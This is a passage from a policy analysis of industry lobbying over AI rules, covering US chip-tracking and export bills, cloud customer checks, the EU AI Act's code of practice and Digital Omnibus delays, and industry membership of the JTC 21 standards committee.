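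In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' main US trade body, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately taken a different view. When he raised technical safeguards with its representatives, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this."

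Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only source for this conversation. He said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. But other evidence makes it plausible:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".
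- Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in. It would not discuss whether the tool could help prevent smuggling.
- Independent experts told Reuters that the necessary technology was readily available, with much of it already in Nvidia's chips.
- Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two sources whom Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites from Reuters.

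The association and Nvidia could both be right, because chip tracking can be feasible to develop without being ready to use. Alphabet tracks chips in its own data centres, where nobody is trying to deceive it, whereas tracking for export enforcement has to work even when a customer may disconnect or tamper with the chip. The association also represents companies with fewer engineers than Nvidia.

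The industry's demand for proof is harder to defend. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because global validation requires the deployment that the associations oppose. A trial with a few large foreign customers would be an obvious compromise, and Nvidia may already be moving toward one. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported in December that the company would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

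The sponsors have also written the bill to address some objections. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that leaves out consumer hardware, bars features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until officials have studied them. Foster had originally planned to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

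### The $10.5 million campaign

Nvidia may have strongly influenced the trade association's position. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, had helped direct its lobbying. The report describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China.

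In *Brian Mast*, Turner (2026) puts the association's 2025 lobbying expenses at $1.8 million, a record for the association, and Nvidia's at nearly $5 million. The earlier, larger figure probably covers several years, several organisations or both, so it should not be added to Nvidia's total.

According to Turner, a former official of the association said that Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. Three people who knew about his communications said he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls. These sources are unnamed and may have grievances, but their accounts are more specific than most evidence of industry influence because they describe who lobbied, whom he approached and what he wanted.

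If Nvidia steered the association's lobbying while telling Foster that tracking was possible, the association's public doubts about tracking look less like an independent technical judgement. But nobody has shown that Teter wrote or approved the "potentially infeasible" statement.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia's broadest argument against export controls is that they damage American leadership. Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent while Chinese competitors gained. On this view, Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will build software for Chinese ones, and Nvidia will lose customers and the revenue it would have spent on research.

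Nvidia also says export controls accomplish little. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that governments and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia comparing the security threat from commercial chip sales to that from jetliners and pickup trucks, and says Huang has claimed that the Chinese military will not use American chips. The Action Fund opposes Nvidia and chose those remarks, so they may not be Nvidia's strongest arguments.

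Tracking raises a separate concern about security. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access to chips or a remote off switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would undermine trust in American technology. Foreign customers might reasonably avoid a chip that another government could turn off.

Nvidia says it obeys the law but cannot police everyone who handles its products. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, made this point to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. At the hearing, he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

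The security argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location check, which need not let anyone disable a chip. The draft that CSIS describes reflects this difference. The supply-chain argument favours tracking, because a seller whose customer does not want its chips inspected would learn more from a chip that could report its own location than from asking to visit. Huang testified that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials were investigating over possible diversion, had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

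The strength of the "drop in the bucket" argument depends on the danger being considered. Smuggled chips might hardly affect China's total computing power, which matters for economic and military competition. But about 32,000 H100s in one place could train a model above the American frontier threshold in three months, so a small share of the national total could be enough for one dangerous training run. China's legal supply could also support such a run, so stopping smuggling would not eliminate the risk.

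Nvidia's leadership argument is the most important for catastrophic risk, although the company makes it for commercial reasons. If the controls lead China to build its own chip industry, the United States will lose much of its ability to see or limit what Chinese developers train, and with it the leverage that later safety measures depend on. But the Chinese government was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls began, and would probably have continued without them. In December 2025 Nvidia's H200 was still better than any Chinese product, according to TTNews.

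### Checks on cloud customers

Developers can rent chips by the hour from cloud companies instead of owning them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs.

The first part resembled the checks that banks perform on new customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify the identity of foreign customers, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same. They would also have had to certify their procedures to the department every year.

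The second part would have given providers 15 days to report a foreign customer's purchase that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating an attack. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for these reports, set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster.

Trade groups for cloud, software and internet companies objected in their comments to the cost, the effect on customers' privacy and the risk that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Some also doubted that the checks would stop criminals, who can use stolen identities. This objection applies more to a hacker renting a few servers than to a developer spending $100 million on a training run, because a provider negotiates a contract of that size in person and usually knows who is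 paying.

Not all cloud companies opposed the principle. Microsoft proposed a "know your customer" duty for AI infrastructure in 2023, before the department published its rule. This may reflect genuine concern about misuse, but a large provider can also afford customer checks more easily than a small competitor can.

The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. On his first day back in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting of training runs. The customer checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so his administration could have continued them. The change of government is enough to explain the loss of the reporting duty. Industry objections may have delayed the rule during 2024, but there is no clear evidence that they did.

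Cloud providers also benefited when California left SB 1047's customer checks out of SB 53. No document or witness shows that their lobbying caused either outcome.

### Renting American chips from abroad

US export law mainly controls the movement of goods, software and technology. Controls on sales do not prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in a Malaysian data centre and training its model over the internet, because the chips stay where they are. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. Such a subsidiary may still be able to rent chips without a licence being granted for a sale.

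The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control this kind of access as it controls exports. It would complement the Chip Security Act, because a location check cannot detect a prohibited user who rents a chip that is where its owner says it is.

Nvidia lobbied on the bill (H.R. 2683 in the House and S. 3519 in the Senate) in early 2026. It has an interest in the outcome because data centres that lose Chinese tenants may buy fewer chips. The bill was not among the three bills that Reuters listed in the Senate's defence package in November. In December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, raised the issue at a hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, saying that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

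The department already has limited powers over cloud providers. It warned them in May 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning is much weaker without the identity checks proposed in 2024, because a provider that knows little about its customers is unlikely to know this.

American cloud companies have conflicting interests in these rules. Restrictions on foreign customers reduce their sales, but also leave more chips for the AI labs they have invested in. Nvidia has a similar tie. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud.

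Cloud providers' stakes in AI companies would matter more if Congress extended reporting to American customers. A provider might then have to report a training run by a company it partly owned, and would have a financial reason to interpret any ambiguity in that company's favour. Google could have to report on Anthropic, which it has invested in and which competes with its Gemini models. A government that relied on cloud reports would need an independent way to check them, such as electricity records or outside audits.

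### National security or catastrophic risk?

Most politicians who support chip controls want to keep China behind, and slowing American developers would defeat that purpose. Scott told the hearing that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that losing was "not an option". The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act likewise began by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI ecosystem, though Nvidia uses nearly the same goal to argue for selling more chips.

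Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, treated the two concerns separately. She said she wanted to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI and would fight for this in the next Congress. But she argued that people who disagreed about AI regulation could still agree that the Chinese military should not use American technology. This distinction explains how Heritage and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund came to support the same tracking bill.

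Some controls serve both purposes better than others:

| Measure | Use for national security | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Unclear: slows Chinese developers but may speed up American ones |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Lets Congress challenge chip sales to China | Limited to foreign developers |
| MATCH Act | Slows China's chip industry | Could keep production in fewer countries, which makes it easier to monitor |
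| Chip Security Act | Helps officials detect smuggling | Could help verify an agreement to limit training |
| Remote Access Security Act | Restricts foreign use of American chips | Could block a dangerous foreign training run |
| 2024 cloud proposal | Identifies foreign customers who may be hackers | Would have alerted officials to some large foreign training runs |

All six measures target foreign buyers or users. None of them would stop a lab in San Francisco from training a model that escaped its control. Someone worried about catastrophe might still support them because a larger American lead could give American labs time to be careful. That benefit depends on the labs using the time for safety, and on China not responding by taking more risks to catch up.

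Location checks are the most useful of these measures for both purposes, because the same signal that reveals a smuggled chip could help inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre. Nvidia's opposition to the Chip Security Act therefore affects catastrophic risk, even though the company's arguments are about trade. This is evidence against the view that incumbents are irrelevant.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. If the bill covered chips inside the United States, the government could use it to stop an American lab's training run as well as a Chinese one. Cloud providers and chip makers would then have to take a position on controls over their largest domestic customers, which the export bills have not so far required.

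## Industry lobbying on the EU's code of practice and delayed AI Act duties

The EU's AI Act already included duties on frontier models (Chapter V) and rules on high-risk uses (Chapter III), so incumbents could lobby over both. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies asked the European Commission to postpone both. The EU later postponed the duties on high-risk uses but left those on models in place. Companies also lobbied to soften the code of practice for frontier models, but nearly all the documented lobbying on its safety measures came from developers.

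### Who had access to the drafting

Chapter V leaves most of the detail of what developers must do to the code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to write the code. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's AI Office chose the experts partly for their lack of financial interests. They received 427 submissions before they started, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

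*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that the experts also held workshops for model developers only. It drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, but one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

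Those 350 organisations included European corporations as well as campaigners. A bank or telecom operator that didn't train models therefore had about as little access to the drafting process as a human rights group, though it could still lobby the Commission or national governments directly.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage through the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the experts' own description of the process, which lists workshops for developers separately from the working groups. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not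 require the Commission to include civil society.

Some incumbents worked on the code as consultants. The Commission hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera, owned by Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant to French companies, and the think tank's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A summary can affect what a busy expert notices, but nobody has identified a passage of the code that changed because of one.

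The code was voluntary and needed developers' signatures, which gave them a further advantage over companies that were not potential signatories, such as insurers and car makers. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Wiegand's *Meta opposes the EU's AI plans* reports that Meta eventually refused, calling the code legally uncertain and anti-innovation.

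### How the safety chapter changed

The experts published four versions of the code. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compares them. The first version listed six systemic risks. The second, in December 2024, split the risks into a group that developers had to assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and a group that they could choose whether to consider, including risks to fundamental rights. The third, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory group to the optional one.

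The move of discrimination to the optional group is the best evidence that lobbying changed this chapter. Google and Microsoft had both asked for it, using identical wording, in papers they sent to EU governments. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended to make addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. But the experts had created the optional group themselves in the previous draft. The request also came from two AI developers, and it left the catastrophic dangers in the compulsory group.

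The final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, dropped the optional group. Developers always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to consider whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to fundamental rights, are systemic.

Torchio and Goodger say that late concessions removed whistleblower protection, assessments of whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, and safeguards during a model's development. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests this is partly overstated. Under Measure 1.2, developers are to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training, with lighter tests at set points and a full assessment before release. Under Measure 1.3, they are to reassess their framework if they have reason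 to doubt that it is adequate. The chapter's recitals also link Measure 8.3, on promoting a healthy risk culture, to EU whistleblower law. But the experts acknowledged a gap in legal protection for whistleblowers and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel.

The code has other, clearer weaknesses. Developers must give the AI Office a full report on a model only when they release it, so a lab could use a dangerous model internally for months before regulators saw the report. Developers can also skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The third draft also dropped numerical performance indicators, although the experts said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

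The experts were judging their own work when they called the result the best framework of its kind in the world, but Torchio and Goodger, who are more critical, also considered it an acceptable compromise. The experts had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, and they urged the Commission to keep the threshold of 10²⁵ operations from eventually covering hundreds of models. A company that asks for a higher threshold is not necessarily trying to weaken the rules, since independent experts wanted one too.

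There is little sign that other industries took part in the dispute over safety. An anonymous participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the tech industry" had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but much less than it resisted the copyright measures. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, calling copyright the "make or break" chapter. The investigation describes no bank or manufacturer lobbying on safety, though the investigators were looking for Big Tech's influence and may have missed one.

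### The July 2025 letter

Governments were discussing a delay to the AI Act before Europe's large companies publicly asked for one. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, published an open letter calling for a two-year "clock-stop" on implementing the AI Act. The signatories ran companies including Airbus, ASML, AXA, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* initially counted 46 companies, forums and associations, and the list later grew to 58. United Internet, the parent of Germany's 1&1, was the only telecom group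 on the list with its own mobile network. heise online noted that most lobbying against the Act had until then come from large American technology companies.

This is the clearest case of European incumbents trying to postpone duties on frontier AI developers. The signatories asked for the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, and made no exception for models with systemic risk. If the Commission had agreed and legislators had acted in time, developers would have had no legal duty under Chapter V to assess catastrophic risks until August 2027.

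The signatories objected to complex and overlapping rules, and pointed out that the duties on general-purpose models would start in August although the Commission had yet to release the code. They did not argue that frontier models were safe. The code came out a week later, which made the objection about timing much weaker.

The incumbents are also hard to separate from the developers here. The heads of two European developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, signed the letter. General Catalyst, the American venture capital firm that leads the coalition, had invested in Mistral, and ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder two months after the letter. An airline or supermarket has no obvious reason to want tests for biological weapons risk delayed. It may have wanted lower costs for European suppliers, or simply supported a general call for simpler rules.

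The Commission refused a general grace period, and the duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, they became enforceable only in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones. The AI Act had always included this delay, so the companies did not win it with their letter. The AI Office also promised to be lenient in the first year with developers that signed the code, which gave them a reason to sign. No evidence links this leniency to the incumbents' campaign.

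### What the telecom operators wanted

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Its main purpose was to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The Commission wanted the duties for Annex III systems to start six months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and those for Annex I systems to start 12 months after. It also set latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

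The telecom operators' two main associations, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025), responded in December. They welcomed the proposal and asked for three changes to the timing:

- Companies should have a full year after standards and guidelines were ready, because they could not start their compliance work before then.
- Both lists should have the same latest date, August 2028, to make planning simpler.
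- Legislators should vote on the dates separately from the rest of the proposal, since the Annex III duties would otherwise start on 2 August 2026, while negotiations might still be going on.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the Annex III standards were ready, its proposal would have started those duties on 1 September 2027, and the telecom version would have started them six months later, on 1 March 2028. Telecom operators would have had to follow some of these rules because they use AI to run critical networks and may use it to hire staff or check customers' credit.

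The associations did not mention the duties on general-purpose models. In Connect Europe's *Telecoms industry backs the Digital Omnibus as a first step* (2025), released the day the Commission published its proposal, they had called the high-risk delay "sensible" but complained mainly about the ePrivacy Directive, an older law on the confidentiality of communications. They returned to that law in Connect Europe and the GSMA's *Connect Europe and GSMA comments on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), a response to a separate proposal on data law. That response discussed AI briefly, mostly as a question of when companies may use personal data for training. This fits the view that incumbents are mostly irrelevant to frontier rules.

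The delay they supported could still affect catastrophic risk in one respect, because Annex III covers AI that helps keep power grids and telecom networks safe. A failure there could do enormous damage even if the model was far less capable than frontier models.

### A broader industry statement

In April 2026, 15 trade associations published EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EuroISPA represents internet service providers. The other signatories included Europe's car makers, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and CCIA Europe, the European arm of the American trade group. They shared some of the telecom associations' demands but preferred fixed dates to a timetable that depended on standards.

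| | Connect Europe and the GSMA | Joint industry statement | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | One year after standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Products with their own safety laws | No request to move them | Move all of them out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime | Only machinery moves |
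| Extra time to label AI-generated content | Not mentioned | 12 months, including for new systems | Four months, only for systems already on the market |
| Registration of systems that qualify as exceptions to the high-risk list | Drop it | Drop it | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Procedure | Separate vote on timing | Quick agreement on the whole text | One law covering everything |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Start dates and core duties unchanged |

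Neither group can take much credit for the dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Council and Parliament both rejected the Commission's conditional timetable, and they did so before the joint statement. The fixed dates match the latest dates in the Commission's original proposal. On most of the points still in dispute in April, legislators gave the associations less than they wanted.

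At least one organisation kept trying to delay the frontier duties. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a pause in the whole AI Act until at least August 2028, including the rules for general-purpose models. It too failed to delay those rules. The paper does not name a company or association behind it, so its request cannot be counted as either a developer's or an incumbent's.

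### The law the EU adopted

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline. Legislators justified the delay by citing late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. Those problems, and the earlier requests from Poland and the Czech Republic, make it hard to say how much the July 2025 letter contributed to the delay. Civil-society groups argued in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards.

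The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the rules on which general-purpose models carry systemic risk and what their developers must do. It removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate, and developers can still rely on it. Legislators argued that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

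Other amendments gave regulators more power over developers. The AI Office will supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and can inspect premises and impose fines. Once the high-risk duties start, authorities will also be able to fine a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system without a written agreement on the information and technical access its customer needs. This rule helps incumbents that build products on other companies' models, though neither the telecom associations nor the signatories of the joint statement had asked for it.

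The table includes changes to the code as well as to the law.

| Tier of duty | Delayed | Weakened | Left alone or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with systemic risk | No | Performance indicators dropped from the code; formal approval of codes abolished | Duties to assess and reduce risk, protect models and report serious incidents |
| All general-purpose models | No | Copyright wording softened in the code's third draft | Legal duties on documentation and copyright |
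| High-risk uses (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Simpler registration for exceptions | Main safety requirements |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moved to its own law | Main safety requirements for most other products |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | To 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | No | Duty on new systems from 2 August 2026 |
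| Staff knowledge of AI | No | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a level of knowledge | A basic duty remains |
| Banned practices | No | No | New bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |

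## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI largely because the technical standards for them were late. Private committees write those standards, and company staff and consultants are probably the largest group of members. Companies could therefore weaken the AI Act through these standards without persuading legislators. This matters less for catastrophic risk, because the standards now being written cover high-risk uses of AI but not the duties on frontier models.

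### Steps in making a harmonised standard

Three private bodies write European standards: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical equipment and ETSI for telecoms. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. A harmonised standard for AI goes through six steps.

1. The European Commission requests it. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first AI request in May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025 to match the final text.
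2. A technical committee drafts it. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts, whom the national bodies appoint, negotiate the wording in five working groups.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment.
4. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote. Each settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can join the discussions but have no vote.
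5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

The Act requires a company selling credit-scoring software, for example, to manage its risks, but gives little detail on how. A harmonised standard gives the company a list of tasks to work through, so it doesn't have to convince a regulator that its own method is good enough. Most companies will therefore probably follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

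The June 2025 request gave CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed the deadline. That October they told JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that they adopted one of these, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission publishes its reference.

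### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee, then adding others whom posts or conference profiles described as members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
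|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees taking part. Huawei was the only Chinese company the researchers found. Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also took part. Most of the European companies, including those in telecoms, had one representative.

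The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts above 200. There is probably also a bias in who mentions the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. Consultants have more reason to mention a seat on JTC 21 than civil servants do, because it can win them clients.

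In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that most of the JTC 21 experts came from industry. When a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts that March, however, civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of them, according to the Commission.

The two counts need not conflict. If JTC 21 had 200 experts and Corporate Europe Observatory had already found everyone from a company or consultancy, those 78 people would make up 39 percent. The counts also depend on whether self-employed consultants are classed as independent. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check the categories or how many experts replied.

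Even a perfect count of committee members would reveal little about who shapes the text. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert had seen people from seven countries make very similar points, then realised they all had the same line manager.

*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) found a similar imbalance in interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil-society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part. This could make the small drafting group of October 2025 less balanced than the full committee, because people paid to work on standards are more likely to be "already active".

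Gornet also offers an explanation for weak standards that doesn't depend on lobbying. Deciding how much bias is acceptable is a political choice, and standards bodies avoid such choices by keeping their texts general. A vague standard is therefore poor evidence that a company asked for vagueness.

National bodies cast the formal votes, and civil society is even weaker there. Two of the 89 people on Britain's AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but also helps form it and can choose how firmly to defend it.

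Most of this evidence is about large technology companies. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed thought lobbies from other sectors were negligible. The work of Microsoft, Amazon and Google on JTC 21 belongs in the mixed category. There is much less evidence that banks, insurers or telecom operators steer the committee.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes.

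The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and expects the Commission to monitor their development in detail.

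In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and a dozen had reviewed every draft a year earlier and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. But the Commission resisted most of what the campaigners wanted. It said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

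Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In April 2026 she pointed out that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public might also be entitled to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (summary of decision, European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

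The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle how much influence companies had over the drafts. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the EU's law on standards, with new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it.

### The case for industry's role

The Commission itself makes many of the arguments for having companies on the committee. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification requires people who have built and tested AI systems, and few of them work for charities. Private companies will also be the main users of the standards.

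A related concern is whether the standards are workable. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An engineer who has run such tests is more likely to notice when a test would give different results in two laboratories. If nobody notices, companies could pay for tests that don't make anyone safer.

Companies also want to avoid duplicating work. One that sells software in thirty countries would rather follow a single procedure than a European one and an international one. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. He added that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. That aim deserves less sympathy, since best practice costs less partly because a company can ignore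 it.

Small Business Standards, one of the EU-funded groups, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies don't hold every important position.

These are good reasons for companies to take part, but they don't justify keeping the participants' interests secret. The Commission objected that applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21 would bar AI providers, because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts, but not to requiring disclosure, since a consultant who had to name a client could still attend.

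### SC 42 and the fight over ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 had existing international work to draw on. CEN and CENELEC can adopt texts from SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled international ones.

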